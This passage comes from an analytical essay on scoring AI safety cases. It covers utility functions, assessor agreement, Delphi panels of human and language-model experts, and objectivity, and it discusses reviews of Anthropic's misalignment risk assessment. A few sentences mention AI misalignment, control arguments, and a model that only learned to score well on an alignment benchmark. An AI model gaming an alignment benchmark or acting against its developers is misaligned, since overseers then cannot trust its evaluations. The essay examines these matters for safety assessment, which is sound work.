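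The executives who make the final decision may have little technical background, so Barrett and colleagues recommend showing them confidence visually instead of in text. The researchers think a decision-maker needs to know both the level of confidence and the main reasons for doubt. Clarissa/ASCE, the software for Assurance 2.0, for example, colours each part of the argument according to the level of confidence in it, so that weak branches stand out.

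The user chooses where one colour ends and the next begins, and that choice affects which parts of the argument look weak. In the seven-day claim, confidence from the evidence was 0.6 for detection, 0.9 for updating the safety case and 0.8 for taking the system offline. Only detection looks weak if the colour changes at 0.7, but taking the system offline does too if it changes at 0.85.

### The argument from implicit trade-offs

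The argument for an explicit function has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone has to decide whether to deploy the system.
2. Any consistent pattern of decisions implies trade-offs between the measures.
3. Nobody can check a trade-off that nobody has stated.
4. Decision-makers should therefore write their trade-offs down.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that someone has to decide. Even a finding that the case is insufficient has consequences, since a new system stays out of use and an existing one stays in use unless someone withdraws it. But the decision belongs to a board or regulator, so an outside reviewer can report several findings and leave them to the board or regulator to combine. A yes-or-no decision also needs only a rule, which need not include a score.

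The claim about consistent decisions is partly right. Suppose a board has decided four cases, all of them sound. The loss is what the company expects if the top claim is true, which avoids counting doubt about the claim twice.

| Case | Confidence | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $1 million | Deploy |
| 2 | 95% | $6 million | Refuse |
| 3 | 95% | $4 million | Deploy |
| 4 | 90% | $3 million | Refuse |

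Case 2 has five more percentage points of confidence than case 1 and $5 million more expected loss. The board accepted case 1 and refused case 2, so if it trades confidence against expected loss at a fixed rate, it values a percentage point at less than $1 million. By the same reasoning, its decisions on cases 3 and 4 imply a value above $0.2 million, which leaves a fivefold range for the rate.

But a board can be consistent without having an exchange rate. It might deploy a system whenever confidence is at least 90% and the expected loss is at most $2 million. It would then accept a case with exactly 90% confidence and a $2 million loss but refuse one with 99% confidence and a $2.1 million loss, so nine percentage points of confidence would be worth less than $100,000. It would also refuse a case with 89% confidence and no expected loss, so one percentage point would be worth more than $2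 million. No fixed rate fits both refusals.

Choosing thresholds still involves trade-offs. Under the deployment rule, required confidence is 1 − B/(qL), so a threshold of 90% is right when the expected loss from a false claim is ten times the benefit of deployment. A board that requires 90% for every system assumes that this ratio is the same for all of them.

Real decisions may not be consistent. In a standard example that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, 1% of a population has a disease, and a test detects every case but gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease, yet people asked to estimate that chance say 85% on average. The usual explanation is that they overlook how rare the disease is. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that people are instead judging the weight of the evidence, which is considerable because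 a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by ten. Either way, someone who gives a single overall judgement of a safety case could confuse the probability that a claim is true with the weight of the evidence for it, without noticing.

A panel can reach inconsistent conclusions even when each member is consistent. Three reviewers might agree that a system should go into use only if its argument is sound and its residual risk is acceptable. One reviewer accepts both, another accepts only the argument, and the third accepts only the risk. The panel then finds the argument sound by two votes to one and the risk acceptable by the same margin, but two of the three reviewers would refuse deployment. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A written rule would have to state whether the panel votes on the findings or on the decision.

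If the board's past decisions are inconsistent, they may not reflect any stable trade-offs, and a utility function fitted to them would represent nobody's preferences. The board would then have to choose its trade-offs. It would still have reason to write them down, but they would be a new policy rather than a description of the old one.

Unstated trade-offs are also mostly impossible to check. Outsiders can infer something about them from past decisions, but even four decisions that were easy to compare left a fivefold range, and frontier AI companies have made few like that. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. She also complains that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether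 a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. If a model has merely learned to do well on an alignment benchmark, publishing the weight on that benchmark lets readers check the arithmetic but not whether the score measures alignment.

An ordered list of tests already makes the trade-offs partly explicit. Assurance 2.0 states that high probability cannot make up for an unsound argument, and because this rule is a veto, it has to be a separate test anyway. The thresholds are much less explicit. Bloomfield and Rushby leave expert reviewers to decide when a residual risk is significant, and they set no general level of confidence for deployment. A company could fill these gaps by publishing its thresholds and the reasons for them, without calculating a weighted score.

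Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a proposal by Clymer and colleagues to turn safety-case arguments into hard standards. Such standards are rigid, whereas developers are supposed to revise a safety case from the start of development until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided. A fixed pass mark could encourage this, because developers would know what score they had to produce. A written rule can be more flexible, though. The deployment rule requires more confidence for a system that could do more harm, and a company can revise the inputs when circumstances change.

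### What "low risk" left out

One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) draws a single verdict from eight main claims of different kinds. The section deals with misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions, and with the catastrophic harm this could cause in high-stakes settings. It claims, among other things, that unknown severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is "very unlikely", that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that safeguards are likely to prevent certain catastrophes, and that Anthropic has considered the right threats. Its overall assessment is that the risk is low.

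Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this assessment for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questions the report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

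If asked for a single rating of overall risk, Anthropic and METR would both answer "low", even if they disagreed about the evidence. Someone can doubt a method, and so give its evidence less weight, while remaining confident in the verdict. If a method would probably have produced a verdict of low risk even if the risk had been higher, its verdict is weak evidence of low risk, however likely it is to be true.

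Two assessors can also reach the same verdict on different grounds. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, one might rely mainly on an inability argument and the other on a control or trustworthiness argument.

This affects how long the verdict is likely to last. The example below uses invented figures. In it, a system causes harm only if it is able to, tries to and gets past the safeguards.

| | System X | System Y |
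|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system is capable | 2% | 50% |
| Chance of an attempt, if capable | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that safeguards fail, if it makes an attempt | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of harm | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of harm from a successor that is certainly capable | 25% | 1% |

The two systems are equally risky today. But if their successors are certainly capable and nothing else changes, the risk from X rises fiftyfold, while the risk from Y only doubles. Two of the limitations Anthropic lists therefore matter much more for a system like X: its models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and relevant capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

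METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also reached a two-part conclusion. METR had much more access for this review, which dealt with AI systems that speed up AI research. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high. A board told only that the risk was low would not have learned that the models might have crossed the threshold.

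### Reporting the score with its components

A company can calculate an overall score and still report what went into it. For case A in the two-case comparison, the board would see that the argument passed the soundness test, that confidence was 95% and that the expected loss was $2 million. It would also see the score of 0.80 against case B's 0.74, the weights, and that B would win if the weight on resolved defeaters rose above about 36%. The report would describe the open doubts in words and state whether the 95% reflects them. A case that failed the soundness test would get no score, so nobody could use a high score to offset the failure.

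Some findings need a condition attached. "Low risk while the models remain unable to do this", followed by the test result that would reopen the question, is more useful to a board than "low risk" alone. Showing which findings outsiders can check also helps. METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, listed the public evidence separately from the evidence Anthropic had shared privately.

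Busy executives may still look only at the score. Requiring them to give a reason whenever they decide against it would at least make them look at the components in those cases. A board that rejects case A despite its higher score might explain that one of the open doubts worries it more than the assessors' figures reflect. The assessors can then investigate that doubt, or correct the confidence figure if they had underestimated the doubt. If the board keeps overruling the score for the same reason, the weights are probably wrong.

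## Repeatability: whether the same case gets the same score

A board that has seen case A score 0.80 and case B score 0.74 may wonder whether another team of assessors would have ranked them the same way. Publishing the function answers only part of this question, because there are three ways to repeat an assessment:

- *Recomputation*: someone runs the same inputs through the same function.
- *Repeatability*: the same assessor returns to the same material with the same method and reaches the same result.
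- *Reproducibility*: different assessors with the same material and method reach the same result.

A written function guarantees only that the same inputs will produce the same score. Recomputing a score can catch mistakes, such as the mismatch between the printed inputs and the published results of Bloomfield and Rushby's Bayesian network. But if an assessor enters 95% where her colleagues would have entered 85%, everyone who recomputes the score from her inputs will get the same result, and their agreement is no evidence that 95% was right.

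Assessors can also differ before they enter any numbers. They may disagree about whether to treat 19 hazards separately or merge them, a difference that cut the rating of a safety argument from 0.765 to 0.079 in an earlier counterexample. They may also disagree about whether three subclaims are contained or diverse, which changed the doubt from 10% to 0.3%. A company can remove some disagreement by fixing the weights and scales in advance, but these differences remain unless it also fixes the structure of the argument.

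### How disagreement passes through the function

To have 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, an assessor needs about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven elements. Suppose three assessors agree on the argument and the product rule, but the first rates every element half a percentage point lower than the second does, and the third rates every element half a point higher. Suppose also that deployment is worth $1 million and a false claim would cost $20 million on average, so the deployment rule requires 95% confidence.

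| Confidence in each element | Confidence in the claim | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.8% | 91.9% | $1.62 million | Refuse |
| 99.3% | 95.2% | $0.96 million | Deploy |
| 99.8% | 98.6% | $0.28 million | Deploy |

Few people could say whether they are 98.8% or 99.3% sure that a company will follow its shutdown protocol under pressure, but here, whether the system goes into use depends on that difference.

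The product rule amplifies the disagreement because small doubts nearly add up. A half-point disagreement on each of seven elements becomes a 3.3-point disagreement on the claim. This assumes that the cautious assessor is cautious about every element. If the half-point errors were independent, some would cancel out, and the typical error in the result would be about 1.3 points.

A weighted average reduces independent errors but not a consistent bias. With seven equally weighted subclaims, independent errors of half a point typically leave an error of 0.2 points in the average. But an assessor who is half a point too cautious about every subclaim is also half a point too cautious about the average.

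When subclaims are diverse, their doubts multiply. How this affects disagreement between assessors depends on whether the company uses combined doubt or expected loss. Suppose one assessor has doubts of 5% and 10% about two independent methods, and another has doubts of 10% and 20%. Their combined doubts are 0.5% and 2%, so differences of five and ten percentage points shrink to 1.5. But expected loss is proportional to doubt, so the second assessor's expected loss is four times the first's.

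A pass mark can turn a small difference into opposite verdicts. If assessors' results for a case follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two points, and their average is exactly on the pass mark, two assessors will disagree about the verdict half the time. If the average is four points above the mark, they disagree less than 5% of the time. The pass mark also hides the disagreement between the assessors with 95.2% and 98.6% confidence, who both say "deploy".

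Rankings are less vulnerable to a consistent bias. In the two-case comparison, case A led by 0.06, and each percentage point of confidence was worth 0.01. An assessor with 88% confidence in case A, instead of 95%, would therefore rank case B first. But if she were seven points more cautious about both cases, the scores would be 0.73 and 0.67, and case A would still rank first. Consistently strict and consistently lenient assessors can therefore agree on which case is stronger even if they disagree on whether either is good enough.

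Replacing numbers with a few broad grades does not necessarily make scores more repeatable. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) proposes marking each claim true, false or uncertain. A claim counts as true or false only if the evidence meets strict criteria or the assessor can justify an assumption, for instance because someone can check that it still holds. Any remaining uncertainty makes the top claim uncertain. Hafver and colleagues chose this rule to avoid false precision and have not yet tested it on real cases.

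Under such a rule, an assessor who is 80% confident in an item and one who is 90% confident may well give it the same grade, but a single borderline item can decide the whole case. Suppose a case has 110 necessary items of evidence, and each assessor independently has a 1% chance of marking each item as uncertain. An assessor then has about a 33% chance of finding no uncertain item, so two assessors would reach different verdicts about 44% of the time. In practice, they would probably mark some of the same items as uncertain, so their verdicts would differ less often.

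### Experiments with several assessors

Few experiments have examined how much assessors differ. Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, tested rules based on Dempster–Shafer theory. An assessor using their method chooses one of four decisions about a claim, from "rejectable" to "acceptable", and one of six levels of confidence in that decision, from "lack of confidence" to "for sure". Software converts the words into numbers and combines them. Cyra and Górski had no evidence on how far apart the numbers should be, so they ran an experiment to find out.

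The participants were 31 final-year master's students in information technology who had attended a two-hour lecture on the subject. Each student received five short examples of one of three types of argument. For each example, the student saw ten random sets of grades for the premises, or for the separate arguments where there were several, and graded the conclusion each time. Each student made 50 judgements in this way, then repeated ten of them, chosen at random.

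Cyra and Górski used 24 of the questionnaires to measure how far a student's repeated grades were from the original ones, and how far the students' grades were from the rule's results. The table gives root-mean-square differences, where 1 is the distance between neighbouring grades.

| Type of argument | Students | Repeat: confidence | Repeat: decision | Against the rule: confidence | Against the rule: decision |
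|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative arguments | 8 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| Complementary premises | 10 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| All premises necessary | 6 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

When students graded the same conclusion twice from the same premises, their grades typically changed by about one level of confidence, for example from "high" to "very high". The rule would have removed this variation, because it always gives the same result for the same premises. Its results differed from the students' grades by about as much as each student's two grades differed from each other, which Cyra and Górski consider the best fit possible with these data. However, they had tuned the numbers behind the grades to the same data, so the fit could be worse for new assessors.

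The experiment measured repeatability, not reproducibility, because the published figures compare each student's answers with one another and with the rule, but not with other students' answers. It may also have made the students look more consistent than they were. Cyra and Górski excluded some students for apparently unreasonable answers, which they identified partly by comparison with the rest of the group. More importantly, the students received the grades for the premises, so they did not have to assess any evidence. Assessors of a real safety case have to grade the premises themselves, and the function cannot reduce disagreement over those grades.

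In *Confidence* (2007), Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright describe an experiment closer to real practice. Twelve experts from several European countries judged how likely a safety function was to fail when called on, using a public case study from a nuclear research project. They gave estimates four times: after a 20-minute presentation, after receiving any further information they had asked for, after seeing the information the others had asked for, and after a Delphi phase in which they could discuss their decisions.

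Three of the experts were doubters who gave the system a very high failure rate, while the others were more favourable. The result was about 90% confidence that the system met safety integrity level 2, which allows at most one failure in 100 demands. But the resulting probability of failure was 0.01, on the boundary with the less demanding level 1, so a slightly more pessimistic panel would have put the system in level 1. Bloomfield and colleagues were mainly interested in the shape of the experts' probability distributions, so they report the split but no measure of agreement.

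The same paper explains how assessors can agree on the most likely failure rate and still disagree on the level. In its model, two assessors can both consider 0.003 the most likely value, which is well inside level 2, but have averages of 0.004 and 0.01 because one is more uncertain. Uncertainty raises the average because the failure rate could be many times higher than 0.003 but cannot be below zero. A company that asked its assessors only for the most likely value would therefore miss a disagreement that affects the expected loss.

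*Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes* measures agreement directly in a neighbouring field, software process assessment. In trials of SPICE, a scheme for judging how well organisations develop software, two independent assessors rated 21 instances of 15 processes from the same evidence. Their ratings fell short of the minimum benchmark for agreement on six of the 15 processes. For three of those six, the cause was a systematic bias by either the internal or the external assessor. Such bias matters for safety cases too, because a developer's own reviewers may be consistently more lenient than outsiders, and adding more reviewers from the same side would not correct it.

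Developers of scoring methods for safety cases have mostly tested properties other than repeatability. Nair and colleagues had found that experts assess safety evidence in substantially different ways, but they evaluated EviCA by asking whether users accepted it. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) evaluated the Certus language with a case study and analyses of its stability, sensitivity and other properties. These tests don't show whether two assessors would write the same rules in Certus.

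### Structured expert elicitation

If assessors disagree, a panel can work out the inputs together. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the Delphi method, in which experts first estimate a quantity independently and write down their reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, the experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until they converge. A study with three rounds usually takes three to four months. For a risk assessment of five US nuclear plants, several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of quantities.

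Bloomfield and Rushby say that assessors should preferably reach confidence figures by consensus. A consensus gives the function a single input, but it is not evidence of reproducibility, because panel members see one another's arguments and one persuasive member can change everyone's mind. To test reproducibility, a second panel would have to assess the same case without knowing the first panel's answer.

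Experts' estimates can remain far apart even after discussion. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help attackers, once before and once after a moderated discussion. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the task used to represent the AI's abilities became harder. A utility function needs both the probability and the size of a loss. On this evidence, the size may be less reproducible than the probability, even though most methods for safety cases concentrate on confidence.

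The procedure can at least make individual estimates more careful. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) used IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a modified Delphi process with a four-step question for each estimate, meant to reduce overconfidence. The study also kept the same experts throughout, because estimating one quantity in a model often helped them estimate the others. This probably makes a panel's answers more coherent, but a panel that misjudges the first quantity may carry the mistake into the rest.

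A panel also needs a rule for merging estimates. In risk analyst Roger Cooke's classical model, experts first answer questions whose answers are already known, and those who do well get more weight. Suppose one expert has 99% confidence in a claim and another has 90%. With equal weights, the combined figure is 94.5%, just below a pass mark of 95%. If the first expert did better on the test questions and gets 80% of the weight, the combined figure is 97.2%, which passes.

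Once the analyst has fixed the test questions, anyone can recompute the weights. But another analyst might choose different questions and reach a different decision from the same two estimates. Good questions may be hard to find for frontier AI, because few past cases resemble a company deciding whether to shut down its main product.

### A Delphi panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues built their panel of simulated experts to get estimates that others could reproduce. Each member is an instance of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, and a script assigns it one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. In each round, every member receives a description of the question and outputs a probability. The script then sends all the answers to every member, along with their mean and standard deviation. After the last round, the script averages the answers, giving more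 weight to members whose answers changed less between rounds.

Each simulated expert's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its answers, so an expert with a standard deviation of two points counts five times as much as one with a standard deviation of ten. Barrett and colleagues regard stable answers as more credible. But an answer may also be stable because the feedback had no effect on it, and the Delphi method depends on experts changing their minds when they hear a good argument.

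The forecasting questions in their trial came from the website Metaculus. All had known yes-or-no outcomes and had appeared after 1 December 2023, while the model's training data ended in October 2023. The simulated panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters on these questions, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. Barrett and colleagues point out that the Metaculus forecasters had the advantage of more recent information.

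Good forecasting requires more than calibration. If 30% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones. The simulated panel may have been better calibrated than Metaculus partly because its probabilities were less extreme.

Barrett and colleagues then used the panel to estimate the probability that each of eight doubts about the cyber-misuse case was right, and ran the whole procedure ten times. The standard deviations between runs were four to seven percentage points. Seven of the eight average estimates were between 62% and 73%, so a single run often could not have ranked the doubts reliably. For example, the doubt about whether monitoring can keep up with cyber risks averaged 71%, and the doubt about developers' reluctance to shut a system down averaged 67%, each with a standard deviation of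 six points. If the two estimates vary independently and follow normal distributions, a single run would reverse their order about one time in three.

The seven-day claim needs far more precision than this. Estimates close to 100% would probably vary less than estimates around 70%, but they would have to vary only about a tenth as much to distinguish 98.8% from 99.3%.

The ten runs are evidence of repeatability, since they used the same model, roles and instructions. Barrett and colleagues note that users can control the variation through the model's temperature, which sets how random its answers are. They used a high temperature of 1.5 to get diverse views, and found that the answers were too similar at zero. Lowering the temperature could therefore make the procedure look more repeatable without making its estimates more accurate. Because every panel member is the same model, even ten identical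 results could reflect a shared mistake.

Lorenz and Fritz ran a stronger test, using five models and questions with known answers. They took the results of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one result at a time, and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the others. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other agents. Two of the three open-weight models did about as well. The third, Llama-4 Maverick, was off by 10.8 points on one benchmark. Models from different developers can reach similar estimates that are roughly right.

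Much of this accuracy depended on telling the models which agents were involved. Without the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and results on two of the benchmarks fell from above 0.9 to below zero. The models would presumably do worse on a new system about which little has been published, which is often when a company needs a safety case. Their estimates of their own uncertainty were also poor. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

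Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts, and the simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. In a study of ransomware, the estimates differed systematically at first. The written reasons showed that the question was ambiguous, and the estimates became consistent once Lorenz and Fritz clarified it. Some disagreement between assessors may likewise be about what a claim means, and a company could remove it by rewording the claim.

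Other differences between humans and models are harder to remove. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the nine human experts, but their estimates of quantities were often significantly lower. They estimated a lower total risk and expressed less uncertainty. A company that replaced its human panel with a simulated one could therefore get a better score for the same system. Nobody yet knows which panel would be more accurate. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, checking simulated experts against real outcomes is a key unsolved problem, and even the human baseline is uncertain because groups of human experts disagree.

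### Language models as judges

The simulated panels estimated single quantities, but a company might also ask a language model to judge a whole argument. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (*LLMs as Judges*, 2025) turned established criteria for reviewing assurance cases into formal rules and used them to write instructions for four models. DeepSeek-R1 produced the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1. But the models sometimes made things up or gave comments too general to be useful, and Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and two reviews could score well on all three while reaching opposite verdicts.

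Research on a simpler task gives reason to expect such conflicts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) had six models judge responses to about 350 safety-related prompts in six languages, and measured whether each model agreed with itself and with the others. Different models often gave contrasting judgements of the same input, and the amount of disagreement varied between the six safety criteria. Judging a safety argument is a different task, but it involves a longer text and more judgements, so there is little reason to expect better agreement.

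A company that wants repeatable results could fix the model version, instructions and temperature. But if the developer withdraws that version, the score might change even if the safety case stays the same. Nobody seems to have measured how much a model's confidence in a complete safety argument varies across runs, instructions and model versions.

### Practitioners' doubts and the missing test

Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, two had no opinion, and the views of the other three were unclear. They said the barriers to assessing confidence included the extra work, a lack of guidance, the subjectivity and interpretation of the results, and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted. They relied mostly on peer review, checklists and searching for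 defeaters.

Nineteen interviews are too few to establish how common these views are, and an unpopular method may still be reliable. But the worry about subjectivity is reasonable, given how few experiments have measured agreement. It also applies to peer review, where two reviewers can reach different conclusions without any numbers to show the difference. Expressing confidence in words doesn't necessarily avoid the problem either. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted an assessment of a "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure.

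No published experiment appears to have tested whether a full utility function makes judgements of safety cases more reproducible. Such an experiment would need several assessors to judge the same cases from the raw evidence. Half could use the function and half could give an overall judgement in their usual way. Repeating some cases after a few weeks would also measure repeatability. The cases should include some near the pass mark, because assessors may agree on clear cases with any method.

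The experimenters would also have to allow for agreement by chance. If two assessors each approve 90% of cases at random, they will agree on 82% of them on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If assessors with those approval rates agreed on 91% of cases, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

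## Objectivity: what a written function adds

Even if an experiment found that assessors agree perfectly when they use a utility function, they could all be wrong about the system. Whether their verdict would still count as objective depends on what "objective" means.

### Four senses of objectivity

Douglas (2013), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, distinguishes eight senses of the word and argues that none of them reduces to another. What they share is an appeal for trust: someone who calls a result objective endorses it and thinks others should too. Four broad senses matter for scoring safety cases:

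- *Correspondence to fact*: the judgement describes the world correctly. A room may feel warm to one person and cold to another, but it has only one temperature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, "objective" is a success word in this sense, so a false claim cannot be objective, however carefully someone reached it.
- *Freedom from personal values*: the assessor's wishes and interests do not influence the judgement.
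- *Following a fixed procedure*: the result is the same whoever carries out the procedure. Douglas gives the example of a multiple-choice test, where everyone who marks it with the same answer key gets the same score.
- *Agreement among informed people*: competent observers reach the same judgement.

Checking whether a result corresponds to fact requires investigating the facts, so Douglas describes two practical signs that a result is reliable: people can use it successfully for other purposes, or several independent methods lead to it. For example, testing and static analysis might both support a claim that software contains no unreachable code.

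A modest version of freedom from values forbids using values in place of evidence, so a developer's wish for a system to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. A strict version excludes values altogether. Douglas defends the modest version and rejects the strict one, because people need values to decide which errors would be worse. A utility function cannot meet the strict version, since its purpose is to represent what someone values.

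Douglas recounts how the historian Theodore Porter traced the spread of procedural objectivity, in the form of calculation by fixed rules, through accounting, engineering and public administration, where it gave people a reason to trust those in power without relying on their personal judgement. Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison described a nineteenth-century ideal of "mechanical" objectivity, in which scientists followed rules and avoided interpreting what they saw because they believed interpretation would make their results less reliable. This ideal combined several senses of objectivity, and people can still easily assume that a result that is objective in one sense is objective in all of them.

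### The argument from explicitness

The argument that a written function makes safety judgements objective has three premises and two conclusions:

1. The company fixes the function before it sees the cases.
2. The company publishes the function.
3. The function treats like cases alike.
4. The verdict therefore does not depend on who applies the function.
5. The verdict is therefore objective.

Fixing the function before comparing cases prevents a company from choosing weights that produce the winner it wants. In the earlier comparison of cases A and B, for example, the winner changed when the weight on resolved defeaters passed about 36%. But the company also has to rule out later adjustments to the calculated confidence. The older version of Assurance 2.0 let assessors make these by hand, and Barrett and colleagues object that this makes assessments harder to reproduce and compare. They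 suggest limiting such changes, or at least requiring a justification for each.

A fixed function can also become outdated. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, reject schemes that use a system's safety integrity level to prescribe how rigorous its assessment must be. In their view, technology now changes too fast for past experience to show that such a scheme still works. They prefer to judge the evidence and argument in each case directly.

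Publishing the function lets outsiders criticise the weights, but they also need the inputs to recompute the score. McGeorge and Glomsrud, who work for the Norwegian certification company DNV, tried to build a single assurance case for the navigation of an autonomous ferry. They found this impractical, partly because several parties were involved and did not necessarily want to disclose all their details to one another. A developer of frontier AI may be just as reluctant to publish inputs such as its security measures or the results of dangerous-capability tests.

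The third premise is true of every function, including a useless one. A function that ranked safety cases alphabetically by developer would still treat like cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of people settling disagreements by a rule that the person of higher rank is always right. Such a rule could be consistent without making anyone's beliefs more accurate. To be useful, a function must measure the respects in which cases ought to be alike.

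The first conclusion follows only if assessors enter the same inputs, and the few experiments on assessor agreement give reason to doubt that they would. If they do, they all get the same verdict, which is objective in the procedural sense but may still be false. The verdict also reflects values because, as Douglas points out, a procedure removes the individual's judgement but keeps its designer's values. The designer decides which inputs count and where to set the thresholds. For example, choosing a pass mark of 95% instead of 90% reflects a view about how bad it would be to deploy an unsafe system and how bad it would be to hold back a safe one.

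The argument gives limited support to objectivity in the sense of agreement. Douglas considers agreement more impressive when people reach it without a prescribed procedure, because they had more opportunities to disagree. A written function is more useful before anyone applies it, because people have to state their values to write it, and others can then challenge those values.

### A function that leaves out a hazard

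McGeorge and Glomsrud discuss robotaxis, which have repeatedly got in the way of emergency services. Suppose a city compares two fleets with a function that counts serious injuries to passengers and nearby road users. The figures in this example are invented.

| Serious injuries per million trips | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers and nearby road users | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Patients whose ambulance arrives late | 2.0 | 0.2 |
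| Total | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The function uses only the first row, so it ranks fleet A first. Every assessor would get this result, and get it again a year later. But fleet A causes more injuries, because its cars block ambulances more often. More precise collision data or more assessors would not help.

Porter noticed the same weakness in quantification generally. In a passage that Douglas quotes, he writes that it imposes order on hazy thinking, but only because it allows people "to leave out much of what is difficult or obscure". An assessor without a function might or might not have thought of the ambulances, but anyone can read the list of harms in a published function and notice that one is missing. The city could also let assessors report hazards outside the function, and suspend the ranking until someone has examined them. Deciding which reports are serious enough for that would again take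 judgement.

### Where judgement remains

Bloomfield and Rushby call confidence assessments "subjective judgments" and contrast them with objective measurements, such as a record of tests without failures. They think assessors can combine the two into credible worst-case estimates of long-term reliability. The result is still partly subjective, even if every step after the first estimate is arithmetic.

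In *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, Strigini (2004) argues that no method can eliminate judgement, because someone always has to accept the argument. He thinks an assurance case should instead shift judgement to questions that people can answer well. Research suggests, for instance, that people judge probabilities much better when they can count events than when they reason about probabilities in the abstract. Assessors may therefore give better answers if a function's input is how many of 40 shutdown drills finished within a day, rather than how sure they are that a shutdown would take less than a day. Someone still has to judge whether the drills resemble a real emergency.

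Strigini had worked with Bayesian networks and found small ones useful for clarifying arguments and finding mistakes in them. But he lists three problems that better mathematics does not solve: people misunderstand what a formal model means, build models too complex for them to check, and let results influence decisions even when they know the results are untrustworthy. He also suspects that decision-makers can become more confident in an analysis than the experts who produced it. These warnings come mainly from his own experience, and he calls for empirical studies of how assurance cases succeed and fail.

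Strigini also describes pressure to use all the available evidence. An organisation that has spent a lot on collecting evidence wants it to strengthen the case, even if nobody knows how much it should count. This could lead the organisation to add terms to a utility function only because it has the data. He suggests building several separate arguments from different parts of the evidence. Together they may not justify a stronger claim than any one of them alone, but they protect against a hidden flaw in one.

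DNV treats objectivity as something that assessors should examine in each case. McGeorge and Glomsrud found little about it in most standards, but name DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), a recommended practice, as an exception that sets explicit requirements for both the objectivity and the strength of knowledge. They define the two terms as follows:

- Knowledge is *objective* if people have done enough to reduce the risk that someone constructed or interpreted it improperly, for instance because of bias, a conflict of interest or outdated habits.
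- Knowledge is *strong* if it is objective and relevant, and there is enough of it to justify confidence in the claim.

Under these definitions, objectivity does not require reproducibility, so two teams could build different assurance cases for the same system and both could be acceptable.

*Building Confidence* (Haugen, 2025), also written for DNV, adapts Douglas's scheme into three categories: how people produced the evidence, how they reason about it, and how experts come to agree on the methods. The second category includes the assessor's independence from the developer, and the third counts for more when the experts have different but relevant skills. Haugen insists that assessors cannot turn these categories into a checklist and add up a score, because the strength of knowledge depends on how everything in a particular project fits together.

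This is a good objection to a simple sum. Suppose a developer's own staff assess its system using excellent methods that the experts agree on. With scores of 1 for methods, 0 for independence and 1 for agreement, the average is 0.67, which hides the conflict of interest. A function could deal with this problem by making independence a veto, or by letting the categories interact. But for a new kind of system, nobody may know the right interactions in advance, so Haugen leaves the overall assessment to experts.

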